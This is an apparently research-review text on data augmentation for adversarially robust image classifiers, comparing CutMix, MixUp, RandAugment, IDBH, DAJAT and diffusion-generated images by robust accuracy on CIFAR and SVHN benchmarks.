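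An earlier sweep by Gowal and colleagues (2020) agrees with the pad-and-crop result once batch size is taken into account. They used batches of 128 and the plain adversarial loss, and got the highest robust accuracy, 52.31%, at τ = 0.9975. This τ averages over many more steps than 0.9925 does, but because the batches are smaller, those steps cover about one epoch. The neighbouring values of τ gave 52.10% and 52.21%, so the best τ is known only approximately.

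The sweep also shows that the main comparison slightly favors CutMix, because it uses τ = 0.999 for both augmentations. That value is best for CutMix but too high for pad-and-crop, so tuning τ separately would narrow the three-point gap. The effect of τ is probably small for the large network. Gowal and colleagues reached 57.14% with a WRN-70-16 trained with pad-and-crop and flips at τ ≈ 0.9975, and the later study reached 57.17% at 0.999, though the two recipes also differ in other ways, including the number of epochs.

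### Flatness as a competing explanation

Another account of why averaging helps, besides ensembling, concerns how flat the adversarial loss is around the weights. Wu and colleagues shifted a trained network's weights slightly in a random direction, attacked the shifted network afresh, and measured how quickly the loss rose. If the loss hardly rises, the weights lie in a flat region.

They trained a small residual network, a PreAct ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. Test robustness peaked at epoch 103. The region around the weights was flat until then and became steadily sharper afterwards as the network overfitted. By the end, the network withstood attack on 84% of the training images and 43% of the test images. Other training methods with a smaller gap between training and test robustness also reached flatter regions.

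Wu and colleagues then trained for flatness directly with adversarial weight perturbation, which applies adversarial changes to the weights as well as the images. Before each update, it moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss most, by at most a fixed fraction of the norm of each layer's weights, and computes the update at that point. Rebuffi and colleagues list its robust accuracy as 56.17% on a WRN-34-10, against 58.09% for CutMix with weight averaging on the same architecture. The training recipes differ too much for this comparison to show which method is better.

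A flat loss landscape alone does not guarantee robustness. Wu and colleagues found that the network trained with early stopping had the flattest landscape around its weights but was not the most robust. The gap between its training and test robust accuracy was small partly because it had reached only about 60% robust accuracy on the training images, 20 points less than it would have reached by the last epoch.

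The two explanations, flatness and ensembling, may describe the same thing. If several different snapshots and their average all perform well, the loss must be fairly low across the region between them. Gowal and colleagues (2020) suspected that weight averaging might already provide much of the benefit of weight perturbation. Rebuffi and colleagues didn't measure how the loss changes around the weights of their CutMix networks, so their results can't distinguish flatness from ensembling.

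### Why MixUp gains less

MixUp also keeps robust accuracy from falling during training, and weight averaging helps it a lot. But with averaging, it beats pad-and-crop by only 0.91 points, compared with 3.06 for CutMix. MixUp's advantage is smaller because its individual snapshots, though stable, are less robust than CutMix's before averaging.

Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the low level to underfitting, where the network can't learn even its training images well. They varied MixUp's parameter α, which controls how evenly images are blended. A large α makes near-equal blends common, while a small one leaves most images close to an original. The network underfits when α is too large, and robust overfitting returns when α is close to zero. The best result with weight averaging came at α = 0.2, where most blends are faint. Rice and colleagues had recommended α = 1.4 for robust training, far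 into the range where Rebuffi and colleagues saw robustness decline.

By contrast, Cutout and CutMix worked best in the conference paper with windows about 20 pixels wide, which can replace 39% of a 32 × 32 image. So the amount of change to the image can't be why MixUp harms robustness. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that the kind of change matters, because a patch leaves edges and textures intact on both sides of its border, while blending mixes the fine detail of two pictures everywhere. In support, they note that inverting an image's colours or reducing the number of colour levels also harms robustness.

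The fixed attack limit probably adds to the problem. When MixUp blends two pictures evenly, each has half its normal contrast, but the attack can still change every colour value by up to 8/255, so it is twice as strong relative to each picture. CutMix keeps both pictures at full contrast, so the attack's relative strength does not change. Rebuffi and colleagues don't make this argument, but it would explain why MixUp causes underfitting in adversarial training even though it works well in ordinary training.

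### A later study that seems to disagree

Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with MixUp, CutMix, Cutout and other augmentations, and varied the share of augmented images from 10% to 100%. Networks trained with CutMix or MixUp alone were clearly less robust than those trained without augmentation, and robustness fell further as the share grew. Robustness improved only when they added classical augmentations (rotation, colour changes and flips).

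However, these networks were trained without adversarial examples, so they have almost no resistance to attack. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues therefore had to use an attack limit of 1/255, an eighth of the usual size, to see any differences between them. They also didn't include weight averaging in their comparison. The study is a good reason not to expect CutMix to create robustness by itself, but it doesn't show whether CutMix helps adversarial training keep the robustness it creates.

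Their finding about classical augmentations has a parallel in adversarial training, where plain pad-and-crop helps more than switching to CutMix. Their survey of earlier work is less reliable on this point. They report that Rebuffi and colleagues found that CutMix leaves adversarial robustness unchanged and MixUp lowers it, but Rebuffi and colleagues found that both raise it when used with weight averaging.

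### What to expect once generated images are present

Images from a good diffusion model also prevent the late fall in robust accuracy. Rebuffi and colleagues saw this with a million DDPM images even without weight averaging. For CutMix on top of such images, the mechanism leads to several predictions:

- The gain from CutMix should be well below three points, because weight averaging already has a supply of equally good snapshots.
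- Any gain that remains should come from greater disagreement between snapshots, and should therefore shrink or vanish without weight averaging.
- CutMix could do harm in a small network. Generated images already give the network more to learn, and CutMix makes each image harder. A large network has more room for both.
- CutMix should help more when the generated images are poor. Rebuffi and colleagues also tried images from BigGAN and VDVAE, two generators of other kinds, and neither prevented the late fall.

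These predictions concern the direction of the effect much more than its size. The mechanism can't be used to estimate how much extra disagreement CutMix would create among snapshots trained on a million different images, so it is consistent with a small gain or none.

Even with more data, a longer average can also reduce robust accuracy. When Gowal and colleagues (2020) added 500,000 extra photographs, weight averaging worked best at τ = 0.995, with 59.14% robust accuracy. At τ = 0.999 it gave 57.16%, below the 58.41% they got without averaging. With their batches of 1,024, τ = 0.999 averages over about 20 epochs, twice as long as in the CutMix experiments. A test of CutMix with generated images should therefore tune τ separately for each augmentation, because a badly chosen value could hide a gain or create a false one.

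## Random-operation schemes: AutoAugment, RandAugment, TrivialAugment and IDBH

Random-operation schemes alter one image at a time, using operations drawn at random from a list, and leave its label unchanged. CutMix, by contrast, combines two images and mixes their labels. Because random-operation schemes don't combine images, it doesn't matter how generated and real images are paired, and a wrong label isn't mixed into another image's label.

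Of the operations on the list, rotation, translation and shear (slanting) change the image's geometry. Others adjust brightness, contrast, sharpness or colour balance, or spread the brightness values evenly over their range (Equalize). Three more drastic operations are Invert, which replaces every colour value v with 255 − v; Solarize, which does so only for values above a threshold; and Posterize, which reduces the number of colour levels, for instance from 256 to 16.

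### How AutoAugment, RandAugment and TrivialAugment choose

AutoAugment learns its choices by reinforcement learning. A controller network proposes a policy, a classifier trains with it, and the classifier's accuracy on held-out images is the controller's reward. The policy for CIFAR-10 consists of 25 sub-policies with two operations each. For every image, the program

1. picks one of the 25 sub-policies at random,
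2. applies its first operation with a fixed probability and at a fixed strength,
3. does the same with its second operation.

An AutoAugment sub-policy might rotate an image with probability 0.7 and then translate it with probability 0.3, which leaves 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of images unchanged. Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022) report in *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* that the whole CIFAR-10 policy leaves 22% unchanged. According to Li, Qiu and Spratling (2023) in *AROID*, the search for the policy took 5,000 GPU-hours, so studies of robustness normally reuse the published version. The search maximises clean accuracy in ordinary training, so the resulting policy may not suit adversarial training.

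RandAugment replaces AutoAugment's search with two parameters, N and M. It draws N operations at random, each equally likely, and applies them one after another at a common strength M. If strength 10 means a rotation of 30 degrees, strength 3 means 9 degrees. Trying a dozen combinations of N and M is practical even in adversarial training.

TrivialAugment, which Müller and Hutter introduced in 2021, has nothing to tune. It applies one randomly chosen operation to each image, at a random strength. In ordinary training it matches AutoAugment, which suggests that AutoAugment's compute-heavy search was unnecessary in that setting.

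### Results on a WRN-28-10 with weight averaging

Rebuffi and colleagues tested AutoAugment and RandAugment on CIFAR-10 with the same recipe as in their CutMix experiments. For RandAugment, they tried N from 1 to 3 with M = 1, 3, 5 and 7, and kept the best of the twelve settings. They again measured robust accuracy under AA+MT.

| Augmentation | Robust (%) | Clean (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pad-and-crop | 54.44 | 84.32 |
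| RandAugment | 55.46 | 86.65 |
| AutoAugment | 55.68 | 86.51 |
| RandAugment without Invert, Posterize and Solarize | 56.51 | 86.30 |
| CutMix | 57.50 | 86.09 |
| RandAugment without those three, plus CutMix | 58.09 | not reported |

In the conference paper by Rebuffi and colleagues, AutoAugment and RandAugment each improve robust accuracy by about one point and clean accuracy by about two points over pad-and-crop. Their March 2021 preprint reported that both schemes raise clean accuracy but lower robust accuracy. The conference paper doesn't mention the change, but it specifies that AutoAugment was combined with pad-and-crop, and that the RandAugment code came from the timm library because a small M in the original code can still produce a strong Posterize. Either detail may account for the difference. The conference results supersede the preprint's claim that these schemes reduce robustness.

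Adding CutMix to the shortened RandAugment gives 58.09%, which is 0.59 points above CutMix alone. That is more than twice the spread between repeated CutMix runs, so the gain is probably real but small. It looks less dependable in a later experiment by Li and colleagues, who added CutMix to a list of random operations on a WRN-34-10 trained for 400 epochs. Without weight averaging, CutMix raised the best robust accuracy from 55.56% to 56.44%. With weight averaging, the best accuracy barely changed, from 57.31% to 57.32%, and CutMix only kept accuracy from falling by the last epoch.

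### Which operations do harm

To find the harmful operations, Rebuffi and colleagues cut RandAugment's list to a single operation, set N = 1, and trained a WRN-28-10 with it. They did this for each of 15 operations at two strengths. The table gives each operation's difference in points from the median operation, which scored 53.61% at M = 3 and 53.81% at M = 5.

| Operation | M = 3 | M = 5 |
|---|---|---|
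| Invert | −6.84 | −5.18 |
| Posterize | −0.59 | −4.20 |
| Solarize | −2.15 | +0.49 |
| Contrast | +1.17 | +0.20 |
| Brightness | +0.98 | +0.59 |
| Equalize | +0.78 | +0.59 |
| The other nine | −0.59 to +0.78 | −0.68 to +0.68 |

These scores come from 1,024 held-out images, not the test set, so one image changes a score by about 0.1 points and the standard error of a single score is about 1.6 points. Posterize at M = 5 and Invert both lower the score by far more than this error, but the ranking of the other operations is mostly noise. Each figure is relative to the median operation, so a positive one doesn't mean that the operation beats pad-and-crop.

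Solarize is harmful at M = 3 but not at M = 5. This may be chance, or the code may raise the threshold as M increases. A higher threshold leaves more of the image unchanged, which would make Solarize milder at M = 5.

Removing the three operations raised RandAugment's test score by 1.05 points, which is better evidence than the table. AROID, a method by Li and colleagues, provides some independent support. It trains a second network alongside the classifier to choose operations for each image. On CIFAR-10, this network came to favour Equalize and Sharpness and to avoid Solarize, Posterize and Rotate.

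Other single-operation tests gave partly different results. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) tested operations individually with a ResNet-18 on a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes have far fewer images than others. Only Contrast improved robustness by itself. Solarize, AutoContrast and Equalize clearly lowered it, yet including these three in the full list still helped. The paper explains this by arguing that variety matters more than the merit of each operation. Addepalli and colleagues also used a ResNet-18, but on ordinary CIFAR-10, and found Contrast among the worst operations. It cut robust accuracy from 50.00% to 46.54%, and Brightness cut it to 46.42%. The three studies differ in network, strengths and attack, so a list of good operations can't be carried over from one recipe to another, though leaving out Invert looks safe.

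### TrivialAugment in adversarial training

TrivialAugment applies one operation per image, as the single-operation test does, so the test's results are relevant to it. The version in torchvision, PyTorch's image library, has 14 operations, including Posterize and Solarize but not Invert. If all 14 are equally likely, one image in seven gets Posterize or Solarize. These two operations probably reduce robustness under TrivialAugment, but by much less than in the test, where every image got the harmful operation. No experiment here checks this by running TrivialAugment without them.

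Li and Spratling (2023), in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, and Li and colleagues both compared TrivialAugment as a whole directly with the alternatives on CIFAR-10, without weight averaging. The scores below are robust accuracies under AutoAttack in percent, averaged over three runs. IDBH is Li and Spratling's scheme. ViT-B/4, a transformer, was trained for 40 epochs, and the other networks for 200.

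| Study | Network and loss | Pad-and-crop | AutoAugment | TrivialAugment | IDBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Spratling | WRN-34-1, plain | 45.11 | 42.62 | 42.06 | 46.15 |
| Li and Spratling | PreAct ResNet-18, plain | 48.21 | 49.15 | 48.83 | 50.74 |
| Li and colleagues | PreAct ResNet-18, TRADES | 49.10 | 48.64 | 48.04 | 50.86 |
| Li and colleagues | WRN-34-10, plain | 52.26 | 54.60 | 53.86 | 55.29 |
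| Li and colleagues | ViT-B/4, plain | 46.72 | 47.47 | 46.39 | 49.63 |

TrivialAugment gains 1.60 points on the WRN-34-10 (46 million parameters) but loses 3.05 points on the WRN-34-1 (about half a million). On the PreAct ResNet-18 with the plain loss, it gains 0.62 points, little more than the spread between runs. It scores below AutoAugment in every comparison, so AutoAugment's learned policy seems to have a small advantage.

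These results reflect Cutout as well as the single random operation, because Li and Spratling followed the original designs and added a 16 × 16 Cutout after both AutoAugment and TrivialAugment. When they tuned Cutout separately, the best window was 8 × 8 on the tiny WRN-34-1 and 20 × 20 on the PreAct ResNet-18. Part of the loss on the WRN-34-1 may therefore come from an oversized Cutout.

Weight averaging doesn't help TrivialAugment as much as it helped CutMix in Rebuffi and colleagues' experiments. On the PreAct ResNet-18, it raised TrivialAugment from 48.83% to 49.25% and pad-and-crop from 48.21% to 49.18%, so the two ended nearly equal. Yet TrivialAugment's robustness fell by only 0.21 points late in training, so by the ensembling argument it should have gained the most. One reason may be the length of the average. Li and Spratling say they averaged weights as Rebuffi and colleagues did,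 but they used batches of only 128 images. If they also kept τ = 0.999, the average covered under three epochs instead of ten.

### Why AutoAugment helps in some studies and hurts in others

Gowal and colleagues (2020) found that AutoAugment lowers robustness, while Rebuffi and colleagues found a gain; the table above includes both results. In Addepalli and colleagues' recipe, adding AutoAugment to pad-and-crop and flips cut robust accuracy from 50.00% to 48.11% on a ResNet-18 and from 55.58% to 53.99% on a WRN-34-10.

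Some of the disagreement comes from how robustness was measured. Tack and colleagues reported that AutoAugment greatly improves robustness, but they relied on PGD. Li and Spratling repeated the training and saw the same improvement under PGD, but the final network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.71%, only half a point above pad-and-crop with early stopping. On the WRN-34-1, using PGD to choose the best checkpoint also led to the wrong choice. Li and Spratling also suspect that "AutoAugment" means different things in different studies, since some include the crop, flip and Cutout of the original design and others may have used only the colour and shape operations.

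Measurement can't explain everything, because AutoAttack gives both gains and losses. A better guide seems to be how much robustness the network loses late in training when it uses pad-and-crop alone:

| Network and recipe | Late fall with pad-and-crop | Change from AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Addepalli and colleagues | under 0.1 | −1.89 |
| WRN-34-1, plain | 1.26 | −2.49 |
| PreAct ResNet-18, TRADES | 2.23 | −0.46 |
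| PreAct ResNet-18, plain | 5.74 | +0.94 |
| WRN-34-10, plain | 5.63 | +2.34 |

In five comparisons across three papers, AutoAugment helped where there was a lot of overfitting to prevent and hurt where there was little. Addepalli and colleagues' recipe, for example, had little to prevent, because it already includes weight averaging and adversarial weight perturbation, which leave almost no late fall in robust accuracy. The pattern is only suggestive, because the comparisons are few and network size varies along with overfitting. Generated images also remove the late fall, so a random-operation scheme used with them could make the training images harder when there is little overfitting left to prevent.

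Addepalli and colleagues explain the loss differently. They treat augmented images as one distribution and test images as another, and cite a general bound from learning theory:

error on test images ≤ error on augmented images + ½ · (distance between the two distributions) + λ

λ is the lowest combined error any single network can reach on both. A varied augmentation may lower the first term by reducing overfitting, but it increases the distance, and a small network has a large λ. They argue that attacks increase the distance further, because the perturbation of a heavily altered image looks different from that of the original.

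Their measurements only partly support this. The Fréchet inception distance between AutoAugment images and the originals rose from 37.62 to 43.75 when both sets were attacked, but the distance for pad-and-crop with flips rose more, from 24.02 to 33.41. AutoAugment images were further from the originals both with and without the attack, so the attack doesn't explain the difference.

### IDBH

Li and Spratling designed IDBH, short for Improved Diversity and Balanced Hardness, specifically for adversarial training. They began by measuring how hard an augmentation makes the images:

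hardness = robust accuracy on the original test images / robust accuracy on the augmented test images

An augmentation's hardness is measured on a network trained adversarially without augmentation, by dividing its accuracy under attack on the original images by its accuracy under attack on the augmented ones. A WRN-34-1 trained this way scored 46.93% on the original images under PGD. Its accuracy fell to about 30% when the images were rotated at strength 15, so rotation at that strength has a hardness of 1.56.

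They then trained networks with eleven operations at up to seven levels of hardness, plus a new kind of crop. As hardness rose, the late fall in robustness shrank. Robustness at the last epoch first rose while clean accuracy fell somewhat, and then both fell once the images became too hard for the network. Variety helped more clearly. When they held hardness constant and enlarged the pool from no operations to ten, both robustness and clean accuracy at the last epoch improved. These experiments used a very small network and looked mainly at the last epoch, so they are better evidence of reduced overfitting than of higher peak robustness.

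IDBH applies four layers in order:

1. Flip the image left to right with probability 0.5.
2. Crop it with Cropshift.
3. Apply one colour or shape operation at a random strength. The list has Color, Sharpness, Brightness, Contrast, AutoContrast, Equalize, Rotate and the two shears, and so none of the three operations that Rebuffi and colleagues removed.
4. Erase a random rectangle. Depending on the version, it covers from 2% to 33% or 50% of the image, and some versions skip this layer for half of the images.

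Cropshift is the new operation in IDBH. In pad-and-crop, the choice of crop also fixes where the remaining picture sits. Cutting three columns from the left, for example, moves everything three pixels left and puts the border on the right. Cropshift chooses the crop and the position separately. At strength 8 it removes a total of eight rows and columns, say three columns and five rows, and places the remaining 29 × 27 piece at a random position on a black 32 × 32 background. The same strength therefore produces many more distinct images than in pad-and-crop, and always removes the same total number of rows and columns.

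Li and Spratling set the strengths by a grid search over 80 combinations, each requiring a full adversarial training run. According to Li and colleagues, the search took 412 GPU-hours for a PreAct ResNet-18.

On that network, IDBH reached 50.74% under AutoAttack, 2.53 points above pad-and-crop. It still reached 50.15% with pad-and-crop in place of Cropshift, so most of the gain comes from the other layers and their tuning. *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023) reports a similar 50.66% for IDBH alone, and 52.30% for IDBH with weight averaging and its own training recipe.

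On a WRN-34-10 trained for 200 epochs, Li and Spratling used IDBH to raise robust accuracy from 53.42% to 55.83% and clean accuracy from 85.90% to 88.61%. A milder version of IDBH with weight averaging reached 57.70% robust accuracy. Li and colleagues list 56.03% for CutMix and 54.29% for pad-and-crop, both with weight averaging on the same architecture. The baselines of the two papers differ by more than a percentage point, so IDBH's lead over CutMix is uncertain.

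Unlike CutMix in Rebuffi and colleagues' runs, IDBH doesn't stop a large network's robust accuracy from falling late in training. The weight-averaged WRN-34-10 dropped from 57.70% at its best epoch to 54.10% at its last, so without early stopping it would have lost most of the benefit of averaging.

The tuning matters as well as the list of operations. Li and colleagues drew operations uniformly from a list much like IDBH's and got 49.18% on a PreAct ResNet-18, about a point above pad-and-crop. When AROID's second network selected operations from the same list, the result was 50.57%. Search therefore still seems to help in adversarial training, although TrivialAugment made it unnecessary in ordinary training. AROID's search takes about nine GPU-hours, and on a WRN-34-10 it reached 55.91% without weight averaging.

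### DAJAT

Addepalli and colleagues kept AutoAugment's published policy and changed the training around it. Their method, Diverse Augmentation-based Joint Adversarial Training (DAJAT), makes several versions of every image. One is simple, with only pad-and-crop and a flip. The other T versions are complex, with AutoAugment first and then the same crop and flip. Each version gets its own attack, and training minimises

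(1/(T + 1)) · [TRADES loss on the simple version + sum of the TRADES losses on the T complex versions] + JS

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the network's predictions for the different versions are from their average. Minimizing it pushes the network toward the same prediction for every version.

The versions share nearly all the weights but not the batch normalisation layers. These layers subtract a mean from each feature, divide by a standard deviation, and then rescale the result with two learned numbers. DAJAT keeps one set of these values for simple images and another for complex ones, and uses the simple set at test time. The network can therefore learn from the complex images while the normalisation used at test time stays fitted to simple ones.

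To limit computation, DAJAT uses two attack steps instead of ten and gradually raises the limit on perturbation size during training. It also uses weight averaging and adversarial weight perturbation. The TRADES rows in the table use the same two techniques with pad-and-crop and flips. All results in the table are AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Epochs | ResNet-18 | WRN-34-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
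| TRADES | 110 | 49.67 | 55.87 |
| TRADES | 200 | 51.45 | 56.17 |
| DAJAT, one complex version | 110 | 51.06 | 56.68 |
| DAJAT, two complex versions | 110 | 51.48 | 56.96 |
| DAJAT, three complex versions | 110 | 51.56 | 57.05 |

With two complex versions, a DAJAT epoch takes about as long as a TRADES epoch. At 110 epochs, DAJAT's robust accuracy is 1.8 points higher than that of TRADES on the ResNet-18 and 1.1 points higher on the WRN-34-10, where clean accuracy also rises from 85.10% to 88.90%. Part of the robustness gain on the ResNet-18 comes from faster learning, since TRADES nearly reaches DAJAT's 110-epoch robust accuracy by epoch 200. But DAJAT also improves with longer training, reaching 52.50% on that network after 200 epochs with more attack steps.

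The ablations indicate that combining simple and AutoAugment versions of each image matters, not just adding views. Under GAMA, a different strong attack, a ResNet-18 scored 49.88% with two simple versions, 49.71% with two AutoAugment versions, and 51.27% with one of each. The separate normalisation layers are also essential. With a single set of layers and two complex versions of each image, robust accuracy on the WRN-34-10 fell from 57.22% to 53.86%. The divergence term mostly helps clean accuracy, by about a point.

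DAJAT also makes the choice of operations matter less. RandAugment by itself scored 44.66% in this setup, more than five points below pad-and-crop with flips. As the complex augmentation in DAJAT, it scored 51.33%. Contrast and Brightness, which were very harmful when used alone, also beat the pad-and-crop baseline when used in DAJAT.

### How much of the gain from extra images these schemes reach

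Li and Spratling compared IDBH with a recipe called PORT, which trains the same WRN-34-10 architecture with 10 million generated images and reaches 60.60% accuracy under AutoAttack. Their pad-and-crop baseline without extra images reaches 53.42%, so the generated images add about 7.2 points. IDBH alone adds 2.4 points to the baseline, a third of that gain. IDBH with weight averaging adds 4.3 points, and including adversarial weight perturbation as well raises this to 4.7, or two thirds. These two larger figures overstate the effect of IDBH, because weight averaging and perturbation also improve networks trained with pad-and-crop. IDBH alone has higher clean accuracy than PORT, at 88.61% against 87.00%.

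## CutMix alone, DDPM images alone, and both together

In their preprint, Rebuffi and colleagues trained the same networks with CutMix alone, with generated images alone, with both, and with neither. The generated images were a million DDPM samples per dataset. All four setups used TRADES and weight averaging, so the comparison can't show whether CutMix would help training with DDPM images without weight averaging.

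The table gives robust accuracy under AA+MT in percent. "Neither" means pad-and-crop on the original training images.

| Dataset and attack limit | Network | Neither | CutMix | DDPM | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | WRN-28-10 | 54.44 | 57.50 | 60.73 | 60.73 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | WRN-70-16 | 57.14 | 60.07 | 63.58 | 64.20 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | WRN-28-10 | 72.56 | 76.12 | 77.37 | 78.69 |
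| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | WRN-70-16 | 74.50 | 76.66 | 78.31 | 80.38 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | WRN-28-10 | 28.75 | 30.50 | 31.23 | 32.85 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | WRN-70-16 | 30.62 | 33.24 | 33.93 | 35.28 |
| SVHN, ℓ∞ | WRN-28-10 | 56.83 | 57.32 | 60.90 | 61.09 |

The preprint takes the two WRN-70-16 baselines on CIFAR-10 from the 2020 paper by Gowal and colleagues. Under ℓ∞, the baseline that Rebuffi's group retrained differs by only 0.03 points, so using the 2020 figure probably matters little there. Rebuffi's group gives no retrained figure for ℓ2.

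### How much of the DDPM gain CutMix reaches

Subtracting the baselines gives the gain from each method, in percentage points:

| Dataset and attack limit | Network | CutMix alone | DDPM alone | CutMix gain as a share of DDPM gain | CutMix added to DDPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | WRN-28-10 | 3.06 | 6.29 | 49% | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | WRN-70-16 | 2.93 | 6.44 | 45% | 0.62 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | WRN-28-10 | 3.56 | 4.81 | 74% | 1.32 |
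| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | WRN-70-16 | 2.16 | 3.81 | 57% | 2.07 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | WRN-28-10 | 1.75 | 2.48 | 71% | 1.62 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | WRN-70-16 | 2.62 | 3.31 | 79% | 1.35 |
| SVHN, ℓ∞ | WRN-28-10 | 0.49 | 4.07 | 12% | 0.19 |

CutMix alone gives about half the gain from DDPM images on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, and about three quarters for the small network under ℓ2 and on CIFAR-100. On SVHN it gives only an eighth. In their conference paper, Rebuffi and colleagues explain that CutMix doesn't suit SVHN because SVHN images contain several digits. The network has to name one digit and ignore its neighbours, but CutMix also rewards it for recognising a digit in a pasted patch.

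A high share doesn't always mean that CutMix works especially well. On CIFAR-100, CutMix gives the small network only 1.75 points, much less than on CIFAR-10, but its share is high because the DDPM images also help less there. One likely reason is that their labels are less accurate, since the classifier that labelled them gets 79.98% of CIFAR-100 test images right, compared with 95.68% for the classifier used for CIFAR-10.

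Gowal and colleagues tested the effect of label quality on CIFAR-10 by labelling the same kind of DDPM images with weaker classifiers. With labels from a classifier that was 74.47% accurate, the WRN-28-10 reached 58.15%, still slightly better than with CutMix alone, but the WRN-70-16 reached 59.83%, slightly worse than with CutMix alone. So the advantage of DDPM images over CutMix depends on good labels.

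The comparison between CutMix and generated images also depends on the generator. Gowal's group trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with a million images from each of several generators, and chose the best share of real images for each. The gain was 3.73 points with StyleGAN2, 1.55 with BigGAN and 1.07 with VDVAE. CutMix's gain of 3.06 points is larger than those from BigGAN and VDVAE, and a little smaller than that from StyleGAN2.

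Combining augmentations gets somewhat closer to the DDPM result. The best augmentation-only WRN-28-10 in the conference paper used CutMix with the shortened RandAugment list and reached 58.09%, which is 58% of the gain from DDPM images. A WRN-28-10 trained only on DDPM images, with no real photographs, scored slightly higher, at 58.43%.

On TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, CutMix raised robust accuracy by 2.00 points, from 21.83% to 23.83%, and DDPM images raised it by 5.10 points, from 21.56% to 26.66%. This comparison is less even because the diffusion model had trained on ImageNet and so had seen many photographs that weren't in the classifier's training set. When Wang and colleagues trained a diffusion model on TinyImageNet alone, their classifier reached 23.40% under AutoAttack, about the same as with CutMix.

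### The training runs differ in more than their data

The networks trained with DDPM images also had a different training schedule. According to the preprint, the settings were:

| Setting | Original images only | With DDPM images |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 512 | 1,024 |
| Epochs | 400 | 800 |
| Learning rate | divided by ten two thirds of the way through | falls gradually to zero along a cosine curve |
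| Decay rate τ of the weight average | 0.999 | 0.995 |

Doubling both the batch size and the number of epochs keeps the number of weight updates at about 39,000, but the network processes twice as many images. Some of the 6.29-point DDPM gain could therefore come from the schedule, though probably not a large part, because longer training on the original images alone mostly leads to robust overfitting. None of these papers reports a baseline trained on the original images with the DDPM schedule, so the shares in the table are approximate.

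The published accounts also differ on how long the DDPM networks trained. *Doing More with Less* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021), the workshop version of the generated-data paper, and the preprint both give 800 epochs. The later conference paper by Gowal and colleagues gives 400 epochs, or about 19,000 updates, but reports the same robust accuracies of 60.73% and 63.58%.

The reported training times suggest the shorter schedule. Both conference papers report 2.5 hours to train a WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs on 32 Google TPU v3 cores, one without generated images and the other with them. Equal times make sense because each run processes 20 million images. An 800-epoch run would process 40 million and should take about twice as long. This evidence isn't conclusive, since the stated time may describe the setup and not the particular runs in the results table.

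The two papers' accounts of filtering also conflict. The preprint describes drawing five million DDPM images and keeping the 100,000 in each class that a classifier scored highest. The conference paper applies that filter to BigGAN and VDVAE images but not to DDPM images. The robust accuracies are identical, so both papers probably report the same networks, but it is unclear whether those networks were trained on filtered or unfiltered DDPM images.

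These conflicts affect the comparison between CutMix and DDPM images more than they affect the gain from adding CutMix to DDPM images. The preprint describes a single setup for all networks that use DDPM images, so the last two columns of the robust accuracy table should differ only in whether CutMix was used.

### What CutMix adds to DDPM images

On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, adding CutMix to DDPM images gains nothing for the small network and 0.62 points for the large one. The respective gains are 1.32 and 2.07 points on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, and 1.62 and 1.35 points on CIFAR-100. On SVHN, the gain is 0.19 points.

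The smallest of these figures could be due to chance. Robust accuracy had a standard deviation of up to 0.39 points between repeated runs on the original images, and Wang and colleagues found 0.12 points over five runs with a million of their own generated images. The standard deviation of the difference between two single runs is about 1.4 times as large, so it is somewhere between 0.17 and 0.55 points. SVHN's 0.19 points could easily be noise. The small network's result of 0.00 is compatible with a true effect of a few tenths of a point in either direction.

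The large network's gain of 0.62 points is borderline, but other evidence suggests that it is real. In an appendix, Rebuffi and colleagues analyse an older set of WRN-70-16 networks, which scored 61.55% with DDPM images alone and 62.67% with CutMix added, a gain of 1.12 points. The gains under ℓ2 and on CIFAR-100 are also more than a point, which is too large for chance to be a good explanation.

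#### How far the gains fall short of adding up

For the small network on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, the baseline withstands the attack on 7,256 of the 10,000 test images. CutMix alone raises that number by 356, and DDPM images alone raise it by 481. Using both brings it to 7,869, which is 224 fewer than the 8,093 it would reach if the two gains added up. When DDPM images are already in use, adding CutMix raises the number by only 132, a little over a third of its gain alone.

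Even if the two methods worked independently, CutMix would add less to DDPM images than to the baseline, because DDPM images leave fewer errors to correct. CutMix alone removes 13% of the baseline's 2,744 errors. Removing 13% of the 2,263 errors that remain with DDPM images would gain 294 images. The actual gain is 132, less than half of that, so the benefits of the two methods overlap considerably, probably because each prevents the late fall in robust accuracy.

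The gains from CutMix and DDPM images overlap completely for the small network under ℓ∞, where CutMix gains 306 images on its own and none on top of DDPM images. The gains barely overlap in two other comparisons. For the large network under ℓ2, CutMix adds 2.07 points on top of DDPM images, compared with 2.16 on its own. For the small network on CIFAR-100, it adds 1.62 points on top of DDPM images, compared with 1.75 on its own.

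#### When CutMix still helps

Rebuffi and colleagues conclude that CutMix and DDPM images are complementary, but that combining them works best with a larger network, at least under ℓ∞. The CIFAR-10 results fit this conclusion under both attack limits. The CIFAR-100 results, also under ℓ∞, do not, because CutMix helps the small network slightly more than the large one.

The size of the DDPM gain seems to be a better guide to how much CutMix adds. Excluding SVHN, where CutMix barely works, CutMix adds at most 0.62 points in the two comparisons where DDPM images add more than six points, and between 1.32 and 2.07 points in the four where they add less than five. This agrees with the expectation that CutMix should help most where the generated images help least.

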